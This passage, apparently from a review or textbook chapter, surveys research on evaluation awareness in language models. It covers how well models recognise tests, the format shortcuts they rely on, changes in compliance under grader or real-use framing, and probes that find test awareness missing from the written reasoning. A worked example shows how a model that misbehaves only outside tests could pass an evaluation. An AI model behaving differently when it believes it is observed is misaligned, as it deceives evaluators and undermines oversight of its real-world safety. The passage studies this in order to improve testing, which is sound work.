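*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about where each one came from. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that worked well for one could work badly for another.

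The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

These scores may partly reflect differences in the material. The transcripts from real use contained a larger share of coding sessions, and the evaluations contained many short questions. Every model also judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the study shows what they can recognise when prompted, but not how often they think about it unprompted or whether they then behave differently.

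Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied both test recognition and behaviour in smaller open models. Of 37 models, 24 recognised tests better than chance, but the best scored only 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Much of this ability seems to have come from a shortcut, since tests usually look different from ordinary requests, for example because they offer multiple-choice answers. The best score fell to 0.622 on prompts whose format no longer revealed whether they were tests. One version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is about chance.

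One study sent harmful requests to 35 models with four kinds of added context and compared the answers with those to the plain requests. Of the 140 comparisons, 21 showed a statistically significant difference. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models had simply behaved better in tests, these two messages should have had opposite effects. Either message may just have made the models more cautious.

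The effects of context also varied between models. In one mid-sized model, presenting the request as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points. The results also depended on the scoring method. An AI judge found 21 significant differences in 140 comparisons, while a simple keyword search found only one in the same set. Of the 15 correlations between Nayan and colleagues' measures of awareness, only one was significant. This was a strong negative correlation (−0.79) between skill at recognising tests and resistance to the effects of context, so the models that recognised tests best tended to be swayed most. Nayan and colleagues conclude that no single awareness score can show how safely a model will behave in use.

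A model's written reasoning may not show that it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models wrote with their internal activity. In each model, a pattern in this activity distinguished a real user from an evaluator. At the model's most informative layer, the pattern scored above 0.7 at separating ordinary chats from questions in an honesty test. Yet an AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to that test.

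The two measures barely agreed on individual prompts either. Their correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than with a random direction in the network. Strengthening the internal pattern did make the tested models mention evaluation more often, but a developer who searched only for explicit mentions could still miss most cases in which a model has the relevant information.

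Other models mention tests much more often. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model because it mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

These studies show that some models have the ability they would need to behave well only in tests, but not that leading models usually do so. An example shows how much such behaviour could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of the requests it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests. It correctly classifies 90% of test prompts, but also classifies 20% of real requests as tests. Its failure rate is then 0.5% in tests and 4% in use. It would pass all of 300 independent test cases about 22% of the time, and the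 tester would then conclude that the failure rate was probably below 1%.

More tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 0.5%. To learn about the 4%, the developer would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or a record of the model's behaviour in real use.

### Which unintended behaviours each approach can reveal

| Unintended behaviour | Held-out score | Behavioural test suite |
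|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors | Lowers the score, if the test data contain such cases | Reveals and names the error, if someone wrote a test for it |
| Rare errors that someone foresaw | Hardly affects the score | Reveals the error with as many cases as needed |
| Errors that nobody foresaw | Includes them in the total, if they occur in the test data | Usually misses them |
| Errors that depend on being observed | Misses them if the model recognises the test | Misses them if the model recognises the test |

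Held-out tests have an advantage in catching unforeseen errors, because a random sample can include errors that nobody thought to test for. If a model makes a certain mistake on one example in 1,000, a random test set of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one case. Someone still has to read the mistakes, and a single case rarely reveals a pattern. The test data must also come from a source in which the mistake occurs. No number of pictures with the usual layout would have revealed that the network was telling stars from moons by their position.

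Suites are much better for finding rare errors that someone has foreseen. McCoy and colleagues, for example, could generate thousands of examples in which high word overlap does not mean entailment, which are scarce in MNLI. A suite can also reveal unexpected errors when its cases vary in ways the tester did not think important, such as when changing the city exposes a problem with one particular place. Tools that suggest new tests, such as AdaTest, extend the search, but a person still has to decide which apparent failures are real.

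When a model's errors depend on whether it is being observed, it matters how closely a test resembles ordinary use. Invariance tests built from real customer messages are probably harder to recognise as tests than sentences from a template. Li and colleagues designed their software to measure how recognisable a benchmark is, so a developer can use it to find the least recognisable tests. The developer can then compare the failure rate on those tests with the rate in a sample of real conversations. A large difference would be a warning that the model may behave differently when tested, although it could also arise because users ask about different things.
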